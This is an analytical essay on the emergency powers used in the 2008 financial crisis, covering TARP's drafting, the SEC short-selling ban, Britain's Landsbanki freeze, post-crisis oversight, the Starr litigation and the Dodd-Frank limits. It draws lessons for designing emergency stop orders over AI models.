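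The instalments had a similar flaw. To block the last $350 billion, both houses had to pass a joint resolution, which the President could veto, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of each house. Congress did make sure it could vote quickly, by fixing the resolution's exact wording in advance and requiring members to introduce it within three days of receiving the President's plan. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money. If the law had required a vote in favour before releasing the money, the President would have had to win a majority, rather than just keep the support of a third of one house.

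The clause on court review is confusing. Congress applied the ordinary standard for reviewing agency actions, then prohibited any injunction "or other form of equitable relief" against the Secretary's main programmes, except to remedy a violation of the Constitution. Posner and Vermeule observe that ordinary review is a form of equitable relief, so the second provision seems to prohibit the review that the first allows. They suggest that Congress may have wanted to stop courts from blocking a purchase beforehand while letting people challenge it afterwards. That would have been a sensible rule for an emergency, and Congress could have stated it in one sentence.

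On September 29 the House voted the bill down by 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points. One Republican said that too many of his colleagues had voted against the bill while hoping it would pass. Most of the limits in the final law predated this revolt. The rejected bill, as the U.S. Congress published it, already had sections on instalments, court review, termination, a special inspector general and a congressional panel. The revolt mainly led to unrelated benefits. The Senate added some $150 billion of tax breaks, including one for makers of wooden arrows, and temporarily raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. The House passed that version on October 3.

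### How "troubled assets" came to include car makers

On September 21 the Treasury circulated a second draft, whose text appears in ThinkAdvisor's *Paulson Plan Hits Turbulence* (2008). This draft replaced "mortgage-related assets" with "troubled assets". Murphy and Webel noted that the new term covered any other financial instrument, as well as mortgage-related assets, that the Secretary thought he needed to buy for market stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman. Congress kept this clause and also required the Secretary to notify Congress in writing.

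In its second draft, the Treasury asked for something very close to the power to buy shares in struggling firms, before most of the bargaining took place. This suggests that the administration did request the power, although Posner and Vermeule list it among those that Congress granted without a request. There is some doubt, because Murphy and Webel read both drafts as covering only assets issued before September 17, which would have ruled out newly issued shares. The clause that Congress enacted has no such cutoff date.

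The Treasury used the clause eleven days after Bush signed the law, when it announced that it would buy $250 billion of preferred shares in banks. On November 12 Paulson said that TARP would not buy mortgage assets at all. The switch made sense because buying shares strengthened banks directly and spared the Treasury from pricing thousands of complicated securities that no longer had a market. Under the wording of the first draft, Paulson would have had to go back to Congress during the October panic.

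The rescue of the car makers is harder to defend. The White House asked Congress for a law to support them, but Congress did not pass one. The Treasury used TARP money anyway in December 2008 and January 2009. It relied on EESA's definition of a "financial institution" as "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks, brokers and insurers.

Posner and Vermeule accept this reading. They argue that the car makers' lending businesses were larger than many banks. But that mainly supports helping the lending businesses, and the money also went to the manufacturers. The same argument would apply to a department store with a large credit card business. They also argue that Congress might have rejected the bill because EESA already gave the Treasury the authority. Much more likely, the legislators who voted against rescuing the car makers simply did not want to rescue them.

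The Obama administration also proposed avoiding EESA's limits on executive pay by passing TARP money through specially created companies, so that the limits would not apply to the firms that ended up with it. Posner and Vermeule call this reading of the statute questionable at best. Officials thus stretched the new statute within months of its passage, much as they had stretched Section 13(3) to take most of AIG's shares.

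### Was it politics or law that limited the Treasury?

Posner and Vermeule compare EESA with the laws Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and conclude that politics limits emergency powers much more than law does. They start from the German jurist Carl Schmitt's claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. Before a crisis, legislators don't know what it will look like and gain little by preparing for it. Once it begins, they can't act fast enough to manage it, and nobody will forgive them for doing nothing, so they give the executive broad powers and hope for the best. Courts review the measures later still, after they have worked or failed, and judges, who lack the expertise to second-guess officials, mostly defer to them.

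In this account, a legislature can win more concessions when the executive fears having no deal more than the legislature does. After the 2001 attacks, Bush's approval rating was above 80 percent, and his administration defied several statutes. In 2008, his rating was around 30 percent, and the administration went to Congress and made concessions.

Much of EESA's history fits this account. Congress granted the full $700 billion and let Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson decide what to buy, from whom and at what price. Paulson made concessions because he needed votes; no court or constitutional rule required them. The car makers' rescue also fits, since the Treasury went ahead with it after Congress refused.

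Posner and Vermeule's theory is too easy to satisfy. They say that Congress would have proved them wrong by rejecting the rescue outright or by managing the purchases through its own committees. Almost any compromise falls between those extremes and so fits the theory. Some of the changes they treat as marginal also had real effects. For example, because the money came in instalments, the Obama administration got to plan how to spend the last $350 billion.

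Congress also passed some useful laws before the worst of the crisis. In 1991 it required three agencies to agree before using the systemic risk exception, and it passed HERA before the government took control of Fannie and Freddie. Both laws responded to earlier trouble, which suggests that legislators can prepare for an emergency when a similar one has recently frightened them.

The best evidence that law mattered comes from an episode in which political pressure favored ignoring it. In March 2009 AIG, by then mostly owned by the government, was about to pay bonuses to its employees, and the government concluded that it could not lawfully stop them. In a chapter published by Brookings (2016), Philip Wallach describes the public reaction as the fiercest of the crisis. Elected officials considered some legally doubtful responses but eventually backed away from the worst of them.

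The New Rambler's *Review of TO THE EDGE* presents Wallach's book as a response to Posner and Vermeule, although Wallach agrees with them that officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them". The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the law's wording determined how tightly it constrained officials. The AIG employees had contracts that entitled them to particular payments, but EESA's limit on purchases depended mostly on whether the Secretary himself thought them necessary, which gave courts very little to enforce.

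### What was ready, and which limits lasted

The parts of these laws that worked best had mostly been worked out in advance. Congress had argued for years about a stronger regulator for Fannie and Freddie before HERA created one, and the new agency took control of both companies within six weeks. Britain's permanent banking law was ready on time because consultation had begun a year earlier. The April memo gave Paulson a policy to propose in September, but it did not settle the questions Congress asked about courts and oversight, and the drafting was most muddled on those points.

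The limits that survived the rushed drafting were mainly on money and time. The $700 billion ceiling and the two-year maximum were in the Treasury's first draft and stayed in the final law, probably because they were easy to understand and left officials free to change tactics. The restriction to mortgage assets was dropped because it would have prevented that, and in September 2008 nobody could be sure which remedy would work.

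A spending ceiling restrained the Treasury, but it would do little to restrain officials using an AI emergency law, because ordering a developer to withdraw a model costs the government almost nothing, however many people use the model. The expiry date would therefore matter more, and it should take effect automatically, since a right to overturn an order by passing a new law would face the same veto that protected the last $350 billion of TARP. Legislators would also have to decide before an incident which systems and dangers the power covers, because once one has begun, officials will have good reasons to ask for wording that covers anything.

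## When did governments in 2008 order firms to stop, and what did the orders achieve?

Most of the emergency measures of 2008 gave firms money, but in a few cases governments ordered firms to stop doing something. In September the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, banned short selling of nearly 1,000 financial stocks. The ban made trading more expensive and probably did little to support share prices, but it ended after three weeks. In October the British Treasury froze the British assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that had just failed. The freeze took effect within minutes, but the Treasury had to use a power from an anti-terrorism law, and doing so probably worsened a quarrel with Iceland, an ally.

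### Why the SEC blamed short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. Someone who sells borrowed shares at $50 and buys them back at $40 keeps $10 a share, minus the cost of borrowing. Short selling made up 24 percent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005 (Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, *Market Declines*, 2012). Much of it comes from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy or sell a stock at any time. To serve a buyer, they may sell shares they don't yet own, and they usually buy the shares back within minutes.

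The SEC was worried about investors who hold short positions for longer because they expect a price to fall. Their bets can be useful. For example, the fund manager James Chanos began shorting the energy company Enron months before it collapsed, because its accounts looked suspicious. When it announced the ban, the SEC (2008) agreed that short selling normally makes prices more accurate, but argued that financial firms were a special case because they depend on their trading partners' confidence. If a bank's share price falls far enough, its trading partners may demand more collateral or stop dealing with it, which could cause even a sound bank to fail. Battalio and colleagues reply that this would be a risky way to attack a sound bank, since other investors could profit by buying its underpriced shares. In September 2008, though, few investors could tell which banks were sound.

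### An overnight order

Section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC issue emergency orders that take effect immediately. In 2008 an order could last 10 business days, and the SEC could extend it to a total of 30 calendar days if it thought this necessary for the public interest and to protect investors. The trigger was fairly easy to meet. In a passage quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *SEC enacts new order to curb short selling*, the SEC said it was "concerned" that short selling "may be causing" price swings that threatened orderly markets. The passage contains no finding that anyone had manipulated a price.

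In July, the SEC used emergency powers to restrict "naked" short selling in 19 financial stocks. In a naked short sale, the seller doesn't borrow the shares in time to deliver them. On Thursday, September 18, Britain's financial regulator banned short sales in 32 financial stocks. The SEC issued its own ban that evening, after American markets had closed.

The SEC's order showed signs of haste. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) reports that the order was supposed to cover 799 stocks but listed 797. The law firm WilmerHale, in *SEC Imposes Additional Limits on Short Selling* (2008), told clients whom to contact if the SEC had left them off the list by mistake. Another legal note, published by Mondaq (2008), reported that SEC staff had said informally that the order covered only common stock, despite its wording. Traders who relied on the text alone would have misunderstood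 what the SEC meant to forbid.

On Sunday the SEC amended the order and gave the stock exchanges control of the list. The New York Stock Exchange added 32 stocks on Monday and 44 on Tuesday. Many were financial firms that the SEC had overlooked, but the exchanges also added General Motors and General Electric, which had large finance businesses. Eight firms asked to come off the list. Some of them earned money from other people's short sales, and Boehmer and colleagues suspect they were afraid of looking hypocritical.

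The SEC avoided one known mistake by exempting market makers from the 2008 ban. In 1931 the New York Stock Exchange banned all short sales, including those by market makers, and buyers drove prices up because almost nobody could sell to them. The 2008 order at first exempted options market makers for only 24 hours, but Sunday's amendment extended their exemption for as long as the ban lasted.

On October 2 the SEC extended the ban until three business days after the Treasury's rescue plan became law, or until October 17, its thirtieth day, if that came first. President Bush signed the plan on October 3, so the ban ended on the night of October 8.

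### What the ban did to trading costs

Boehmer and colleagues matched 727 stocks covered by the SEC's short-selling ban with 727 similar stocks that the ban never covered. They chose each match by exchange, market value, trading volume and whether investors could trade options on the stock. They compared how the two groups changed between August and October 2008, which removes the effects of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general panic.

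Short selling in the largest quarter of the banned stocks fell from 28.2 percent of trading to 6.6 percent. What remained was probably market makers using their exemption. To measure the cost of trading, the researchers used the effective spread, which is roughly what an investor loses by buying a share and immediately selling it again:

effective spread = 2 × |trade price − midpoint| ÷ midpoint

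The midpoint lies halfway between the best price anyone is offering to pay and the best price at which anyone is offering to sell. Among the largest stocks, the average spread was 0.29 percent outside the ban and 0.76 percent during it. Their unbanned matches went from 0.23 to 0.30 percent. The extra increase in the banned stocks was therefore:

(0.76 − 0.29) − (0.30 − 0.23) = 0.40 percentage points

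After adjusting for differences in volume, price and volatility, Boehmer and colleagues estimated that the ban widened spreads by 0.35 percentage points, which adds $35 to the cost of buying and selling $10,000 of stock. Spreads barely changed for the smallest quarter of stocks. For the largest banned stocks, spreads began to narrow in the first week after the ban ended. This is good evidence that the ban had widened them, because no other major policy changed that week.

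The researchers think that many fast computerised traders had been acting as market makers without registering. In their view, the ban stopped these traders from selling short, so registered firms faced less competition and could charge more. This is plausible, but it failed the researchers' own test, because stocks that seemed to attract more computerised trading were not harmed more by the ban.

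Battalio and colleagues estimate that the ban also cost traders $500 million in the options market. They add an earlier estimate for shares by Boehmer and colleagues and put the total at more than $1 billion in three weeks.

### Did it hold up prices?

On September 19, the first day of the short-selling ban, the banned stocks rose by 6.68 percent and similar stocks that were not banned rose by 3.48 percent. But Paulson announced his plan to buy troubled assets the same day, which would have helped bank shares anyway. The banned stocks kept their advantage after the ban ended, and by the end of the year they had outperformed the similar stocks by about 30 percent. If the ban had been holding prices up artificially, they should have dropped back when it ended, so the gain looks much more like the lasting value of a government rescue.

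Boehmer and colleagues also looked at 62 stocks that the exchanges later added to the list. These rose no more than their matches on September 19 and did worse during the ban. This test is weaker than it looks because many of the firms were industrial companies, which were least exposed to the kind of panic that worried the SEC. A firm's request to join the list may also have alarmed investors.

Evidence from other countries helps separate the effect of a short-selling ban from that of a bank rescue, because most of them didn't announce both on the same day. *Short-Selling Bans around the World* (Beber and Pagano, 2011) covers 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Some countries banned only naked short sales, others banned nearly all short sales, and some did neither. Outside the United States, stocks under a ban did no better than the others, and by one method those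 under a ban on naked short sales did worse. The prices of stocks under a ban also took longer to reflect new information, especially when markets were falling.

Beber and Pagano measured trading costs as the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices at the end of the day. The table gives the change in that gap in percentage points. The second column is more reliable because it compares stocks within the same country and adjusts for each day's conditions.

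| Measure | All countries | Countries that banned only financial stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on naked short sales | +1.28 | +0.23 |
| Ban on nearly all short sales | +1.98 | +0.46 |
| Duty to disclose short sales | −0.65 | −0.50 |

The size of the harm depends on the method, but both bans raised costs in every version. The result for disclosure is more surprising. Beber and Pagano suggest that short sellers trade less aggressively when regulators are watching them. Disclosure rules often took effect alongside bans, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, requiring disclosure seems to have done less damage than banning short selling, and it would have shown regulators whether short sellers were really attacking the banks.

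### What the officials said afterwards

On September 19, SEC Chairman Christopher Cox said that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets". Financial stocks fell by more than 12 percent during the ban, according to Battalio and colleagues, and steadied shortly after it ended. At the end of December, Cox told Reuters that on balance the SEC "would not do it again", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC's Cox Looks Back In Anger* (2008). By then the SEC's economists had preliminary findings that the ban had made trading harder. An SEC commissioner later said that the ban's costs had appeared but not its benefits.

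Cox also called the ban the biggest mistake of his time in office. In a Washington Post interview excerpted in Wrightson's *Christopher Cox*, he said he had agreed to it reluctantly, under intense pressure from Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman. They thought that without immediate action, financial firms could fail and there would be "nothing left to save". Section 12(k)(2) gave the decision to the SEC, but the pressure came from two officials who would not have to defend the order as their own. Paulson had also dominated the decision on Lehman Brothers, though he had no formal role in it.

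The ban might still have been justified if it made a bank collapse less likely. The studies measured prices and trading costs, whereas Paulson and Bernanke feared that a large bank would collapse within days. If such a collapse would have cost the economy $100 billion, lowering its probability by just 2 percentage points would have been worth $2 billion, more than the estimated cost of the ban. Boehmer and colleagues accept that propping up bank shares might have been worthwhile at that moment. But the ban was supposed to protect banks by supporting their share prices, and it probably didn't support them. It is therefore hard to see how it saved a bank, unless the announcement itself calmed the banks' lenders, which none of these studies tested.

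### Britain freezes an Icelandic bank

Landsbanki took deposits from British savers online under the name Icesave, and many local councils had also done business with it. Iceland's government took control of the bank on October 7. At 10:00 the next morning, the British Treasury signed *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008), which took effect at 10:10 and reached Parliament at noon. Press estimates of the sum frozen ranged from nearly $4 billion to £4 billion (about $7 billion at the time).

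The aim was presumably to stop money leaving Britain before British depositors had recovered theirs. The banking law that Parliament had rushed through in February was little help, because it covered only British deposit-takers. It applied to Landsbanki's British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, but not to the Icelandic parent that ran Icesave.

So the Treasury turned to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, Section 4* (2001). To use this power, it had to believe that a foreign government or a resident of a foreign country had acted, or was likely to act, to the detriment of the British economy or part of it. This wording does not require terrorism, or even hostile intent. Lib Dem Voice's *First they came for the Icelanders* pointed out at the time that the part of the Act on freezing orders doesn't mention terrorism at all. The order therefore had a reasonable legal basis, but the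 test is very loose, because almost any large foreign bank failure could meet it.

Press coverage focused on the Act's title, reporting that Britain had used anti-terror laws against an Icelandic bank. *Iceland bank freeze 'used anti-terror laws'* warned that relations between the two countries could fall to their lowest point in over three decades. Iceland's prime minister said he was disappointed by the lack of Western help and would look for "new friends" to lend his country money. The Act's name gave Iceland a grievance unrelated to money, but it can't have caused all of the tension. Britain was also threatening legal action over the deposits, and the order froze funds connected with the bank that belonged to Iceland's government and authorities.

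The power was also poorly suited to a bank. Freezing assets is a sensible way to isolate an enemy, but freezing a bank's assets can also hurt customers, lenders and trading partners who have done nothing wrong. According to Gough's *The War Against Icelandic Bank Terror*, lawyers quoted by the Financial Times warned of problems for other institutions that dealt with Landsbanki. The day after the freeze, the Treasury issued a *General Licence* (2008) that allowed certain activities "to avoid detriment to third parties". It amended the freezing order on October 20. Both Houses of Parliament approved the order, as the Act required, on October 28, 20 days after it took effect. The Treasury revoked it in 2009.

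### Expiry dates and borrowed laws

The time limit on the SEC's ban mattered because nobody could quickly prove that the ban had failed. An early draft of a paper by Boehmer and colleagues concluded that the SEC had "probably" succeeded in raising prices, as Compliance Week reported, but the version published in 2013 no longer drew that conclusion. A ban that lasted until someone proved it useless might have lasted for years. But the SEC had to choose an end date within 30 days, and the ban had been over for more than two months when Cox admitted that it was a mistake.

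Other governments kept their restrictions for much longer. In June 2009, about a fifth of the stocks in Beber and Pagano's sample were still under a ban, mostly the milder kind on naked short sales. The American time limit doesn't explain the whole difference, since Canada lifted its ban on the same day as the United States, and the SEC ended its ban nine days before it had to. But the limit let the SEC end the ban without admitting error.

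An AI stop order with a fixed expiry would have the same advantage, though a mistaken order might do more lasting harm. Short sellers returned to the market within days, but a company that has rebuilt its product around a competitor's model may never switch back. Officials would also need a way to renew the order if they could show that the danger remained.

A government that has no law written for AI will be tempted to use whichever existing statute is broad enough, as the British Treasury did. In June 2026 American officials used export controls against two AI models. The Landsbanki case suggests that such an order, even if lawful and fast, can cause avoidable trouble because its terms were designed for another kind of target and foreign governments will judge it partly by the law's original purpose. Officials can fix some of these problems with exemptions, as the Treasury did within a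 day, but it is better to draft exemptions for innocent customers before an emergency.

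## How were the 2008 powers cut back, and did the limits hold?

The SEC's short-selling ban expired automatically, but the older laws that officials had stretched in 2008 had no expiry date, so auditors, judges and legislators had to limit their use afterwards. The auditors improved some later decisions but mostly began work too late to affect the largest payments. In 2015 a judge found that the government had taken most of AIG's shares illegally, but he awarded the shareholders nothing, and an appeals court later threw out the finding. Congress achieved more by prohibiting several of the methods used in 2008 and requiring approvals and reports for others. Officials followed the new procedures in the emergencies of 2020 and 2023, though some of the prohibitions proved easy to lift or avoid.

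### The watchdogs

Besides the oversight board, which included the Treasury Secretary, EESA assigned three watchdogs to examine TARP. Party leaders in Congress chose the five members of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which had to report every 30 days. The President appointed a special inspector general, the New York prosecutor Neil Barofsky, to audit the programme and investigate wrongdoing. GAO, which already worked for Congress, examined TARP's performance and accounts. The table draws on two Congressional Research Service reports, *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* (2008) and *The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP)* (2009).

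| Watchdog | What it could compel | When it started |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Oversight Panel | Agencies had to answer its requests, and it could take sworn testimony, but it had no subpoena power | Members named from mid-November 2008; first report on December 10 |
| Special inspector general | Documents, by a subpoena that courts would enforce, but not the attendance of witnesses | Senate confirmation on December 8, 2008 |
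| GAO | Any records belonging to TARP or to its officers, employees and agents | First meeting with the Treasury on October 9, 2008; first report on December 2 |

The Treasury also had to either correct any deficiency GAO found in TARP or certify to Congress that no action was necessary. The original law did not require this for deficiencies the inspector general found.

The Treasury made its first TARP payments on October 28, 2008. GAO was the only watchdog at work by then, because it already had staff and offices. In its final report, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) counted 18 very large institutions that received $208.6 billion almost overnight, many without applying for the money or showing that they could repay it. The new watchdogs had no chance to question the first of these payments, which did the most to calm the panic.

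They also had to settle what their own powers were. Congress had required 18 kinds of report about TARP, but none specifically on how the banks were using the money. Barofsky wrote to the banks to ask. The Congressional Research Service then considered whether his letter fell under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which restricts how federal agencies collect information from the public. In April 2009 Congress confirmed that he could investigate almost any action under TARP. At about the same time, the Treasury asked the Justice Department whether the Treasury Secretary had authority to supervise him, but it had withdrawn the question by September.

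The watchdogs had more effect on slower decisions. In return for its money, the Treasury had received warrants, which are rights to buy a bank's shares at a fixed price, and in 2009 it began selling them back. That July, the Congressional Oversight Panel reported that the Treasury was getting only 66 percent of the warrants' value by the panel's estimate. The Treasury changed its method, and later sales brought in 103 percent of estimated value. The panel credits this partly to its own pressure, though it has an interest in saying so. A general rise in share prices can't easily explain the improvement, because it would have raised the estimates too.

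The panel and GAO also reported in time for the one decision Congress had kept for itself, whether to block the last $350 billion. Both raised concerns about how the Treasury was running TARP, and some members of Congress wanted to withhold the money unless banks showed they were lending. The Senate released it anyway. Other criticism came far too late. For example, Barofsky's audit of the AIG rescue criticised the New York Fed for paying AIG's trading partners in full, but it appeared in November 2009, a year after the payments.

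The panel found that the Treasury often gave a single programme several goals, such as protecting the financial system, protecting one firm and earning a good return for taxpayers. The Treasury never explained how it chose between these goals when they conflicted, so it could defend almost any decision by pointing to one of them. Congress deserves part of the blame, since it had written at least half a dozen purposes into EESA. The panel also found that the main programme to prevent foreclosures would help 700,000 to 800,000 homeowners, far short of the three to four million that President Obama had promised. That failure was one reason TARP's estimated cost had fallen from $356 billion to $25 billion.

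An emergency order over an AI model would take effect even faster than a TARP payment. A watchdog that Congress created after the order could still influence exemptions, renewal and when the order ended. But if Congress wants the original decision examined while it still matters, it needs an auditor that already exists and has a right to the evidence from the first day.

### Starr and the limits of a late lawsuit

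Starr International was one of AIG's largest shareholders, and its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. In November 2011 Starr sued the government over the 79.9 percent stake it had taken in AIG, and nearly 275,000 shareholders joined the case. Timothy Geithner, who had led the New York Fed during the rescue, testified at the 37-day trial in 2014, as did Henry Paulson and Ben Bernanke.

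In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims agreed with Starr about the law. Section 13(3) allowed the Fed to make the loan and charge interest on it. The Fed also had "incidental powers" to do whatever its lending required, but Wheeler held that taking ownership of the borrower was a separate act, which Congress had never authorised. The government had therefore committed an "illegal exaction", taking property without legal authority. The government argued that AIG's board had accepted the terms. Wheeler held that consent is no defence to this kind of claim, and that the board had been at the government's mercy because its only alternative was bankruptcy.

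Wheeler still awarded Starr no money, though it had asked for more than $40 billion. A shareholder has to show what the shares would have been worth if the government had not acted, and without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would almost certainly have been worthless. The government kept its profit on the shares, which he put at about $22.7 billion. He found this outcome "troubling", because officials who rescue a firm can often ignore the limits in Section 13(3), knowing that no court will order them to pay.

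In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit cancelled Wheeler's finding of illegality without deciding whether the Fed had broken the law. It did so because it held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already refused to sue, and that shareholders could not bring it themselves. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*, so the courts had still produced no binding answer more than nine years after the loan.

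The trial did bring out evidence, because Wheeler made the government hand over legal memos of the kind that Laurence Ball could not obtain, including a New York Fed "Doomsday Book" on what officials may do in a crisis. The day after the AIG deal, a lawyer advising the New York Fed wrote in an email that the government was "on thin ice" and wondered who would challenge it. This suggests that people close to the decision saw the legal risk at the time and thought it unlikely to matter. Starr's defeat gives future officials little reason to expect that such a risk will matter.

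The case is a poor guide to a lawsuit by an AI developer over a stop order. Starr won no damages because the government had saved AIG, whose shares it took. A developer could show that it would have gone on selling its model without the order, and it would be suing over its own loss. But its shareholders and customers might well face the problem that defeated Starr, since the order would be addressed to the developer, not to them. A developer that depends on the government for contracts or licences may also decide, as AIG's board did, not to sue.

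### What Congress prohibited

Congress first restricted the Treasury's power to guarantee money market funds. EESA let the existing guarantee continue but barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for "any future guaranty programs" of the same kind, a ban that remains in the U.S. Code's *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement*. The guarantee ended in September 2009. It paid out nothing and collected $1.2 billion in fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020). Congress had stopped the Treasury from using the fund to repeat one of the most successful measures of the crisis, but left it almost unlimited discretion over the fund's other uses.

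The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, narrowed Section 13(3) and the systemic risk exception. The table compares the new limits with what officials had done during the crisis. It draws on the Congressional Research Service's report on emergency lending and, for the FDIC, on CLS Blue Sky Blog and The New Republic's *When the Next Recession Hits*.

| What officials did in 2008 | The limit after Dodd-Frank |
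|---|---|
| The Fed lent to AIG alone | A programme must be open to a broad class of borrowers; a Fed rule of 2015 sets the minimum at five |
| The Fed bought Bear Stearns' assets through Maiden Lane | No programme may exist to take assets off one company's books |
| The Reserve Bank judged for itself whether its security was satisfactory | The security must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses, and the borrower may not be insolvent |
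| The Fed's Board decided without needing the Treasury's consent | The Treasury Secretary must approve the programme first |
| The FDIC guaranteed the debts of healthy banks | The systemic risk exception covers only banks that the FDIC has taken over; a wider guarantee needs a separate finding and the approval of Congress |

The Fed must also report each programme to Congress within seven days, send updates every 30 days and publish the borrowers' names about a year after the programme closes. The 2015 rule ends a programme's new lending after a year unless five members of the Fed's Board and the Treasury Secretary agree to extend the programme.

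Some of these limits are looser than they sound. The Act counts a firm as insolvent only if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, and Lehman was not in one the weekend before it failed. The Fed's own rule is stricter, because it lets the Fed judge solvency for itself and prohibits lending designed to help a firm avoid bankruptcy. A lending window open to all securities dealers, like the one from which Lehman could have borrowed more, would probably still be lawful, but the loan to AIG would not be. The Treasury Secretary now also shares formal responsibility for such decisions, which Paulson did not in Lehman's case.

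### Closing a failing firm within a day

Congress had banned rescues like AIG's, so it needed another way to deal with a large financial firm that was about to collapse. Bernanke and others had argued that they rescued firms because ordinary bankruptcy would have spread the panic. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the FDIC take over such a firm and wind it down, with its shareholders and creditors bearing the losses.

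The procedure resembles the systemic risk exception but adds a judge. For most firms, two-thirds of the Fed's Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the takeover in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, must then find that the firm is in default or in danger of it, that its failure would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private alternative is available. If the firm's directors consent, the FDIC takes over at once. If they object, the Secretary files a confidential petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the firm can oppose it.

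The judge has 24 hours to rule and may consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of default. The judge may not consider whether the failure would really threaten the financial system, which is the main reason for using the power. If the judge does not rule in time, the government wins automatically. The company can appeal, but no court may delay the takeover during the appeal.

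This is a weak check. A judge with one day to read a complicated balance sheet will seldom find that several agencies acted arbitrarily, and not ruling has the same effect as approval. But the government must write down its case and defend it before it takes the firm, which nobody had to do before taking most of AIG. The Lieu bill on AI would make a company obey first and seek review afterwards. A one-day hearing might suit an AI order when the danger will build over days, but an agent that is already copying itself could do a great deal in 24 hours. Officials did not use the liquidation authority in 2020 or 2023, so nobody knows how well a judge would cope.

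### March 2020

When the coronavirus pandemic frightened investors in March 2020, the Fed opened six lending programmes under Section 13(3). Most were revivals of 2008 programmes, but two were new and bought the bonds of large companies. All six were open to whole classes of borrowers and had the Treasury Secretary's approval, as Dodd-Frank required. The ban on rescuing single firms didn't hinder the Fed, because the trouble affected whole markets at once.

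The rule against exposing taxpayers to losses was harder to satisfy. The Treasury pledged $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund for each of five programmes to cover their losses. This protected the Fed, but as the Congressional Research Service points out, taxpayers would ultimately bear the Stabilization Fund's losses too. In one of the five programmes, the Fed lent to banks so that they could buy assets from money market funds whose customers were withdrawing cash. If the assets lost value, the banks did not have to make up the difference. The Treasury was once again using the Stabilization Fund to help stop a run on money market funds, before Congress had lifted the 2008 ban. The pledge was probably lawful, since a loan to a bank is not a guarantee of a money market fund, but it served much the same economic purpose as a guarantee.

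On March 27 the CARES Act, the main relief law of the pandemic, suspended the ban on Treasury guarantees of money market funds. The Treasury had offered no new guarantee by April 10, which suggests that the Fed's programme had made one less necessary. The Act also gave the FDIC advance approval for a wider guarantee of bank debts until the end of the year. Congress kept the limits in Section 13(3) but provided at least $454 billion to back the Fed's lending.

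It also let the Treasury lend directly to companies, including up to $25 billion to passenger airlines and $17 billion to firms important to national security. Borrowers had to limit executive pay and share buybacks and give the Treasury a chance to profit if they recovered. Dodd-Frank had barred the Fed from choosing individual companies to save, and in 2020 elected legislators chose the industries, set a ceiling for each and wrote the conditions. That is arguably how the limits should work, although Congress acted in an emergency in which nobody could blame the borrowers for their losses.

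### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, and Signature Bank failed that Sunday. The same Sunday, officials announced that the FDIC would protect all deposits at both banks, including sums above the insurance limit. They feared that uninsured depositors would otherwise withdraw their money from other banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023). They used the systemic risk exception and, as with Wachovia in 2008, completed the approvals over a weekend.

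Unlike Wachovia, the two banks that failed in 2023 were already in FDIC receivership, as Dodd-Frank now required. Their depositors were protected but their shareholders were not, and the failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion, according to Reg Report's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in 23* (2024).

The Fed also opened a new programme for banks under Section 13(3), with the Treasury's approval. GAO's *Bank Regulation* reports that Fed staff documented how the programme met the legal requirements and that about $74 billion in loans was outstanding by April 19. The Fed lent against bonds at their face value, even when rising interest rates had pushed their market price well below it. A private lender would rarely do that, and it is in tension with the rule that collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers. The Treasury again pledged money from the Exchange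 Stabilization Fund to cover possible losses.

GAO published preliminary findings on the decision in April 2023 and its legally required review in January 2025. In the review, GAO concluded that protecting the deposits had probably prevented further instability (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). It also warned that banks and depositors may manage risk less carefully if they expect the same treatment next time. In a separate review, GAO found that supervisors had noticed problems at the two banks as early as 2018 without issuing enforcement actions. Supervisors might have prevented the emergency by making better use of their everyday powers.

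### Did the limits leave officials too weak?

Ten years after the crisis, a critic in The New Republic worried that officials had lost the flexibility that saved the economy in 2008. She doubted the liquidation authority would work if several large banks failed together, and thought future officials might have to choose between obeying the law and preventing a collapse. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Fed from 2014 to 2018, opposed House bills that would have tightened Section 13(3) further, saying they would "essentially repeal" what remained of the Fed's power to act in a crisis. Bernanke was less worried about Dodd-Frank itself, and thought Congress had been right to end loans to individual firms once the liquidation authority existed.

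Jeb Hensarling, a Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, made the opposite complaint, that Dodd-Frank had "tried but failed" to restrain the Fed's emergency lending. Graham Steele, in the post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, also doubted that the new limits would survive a full crisis.

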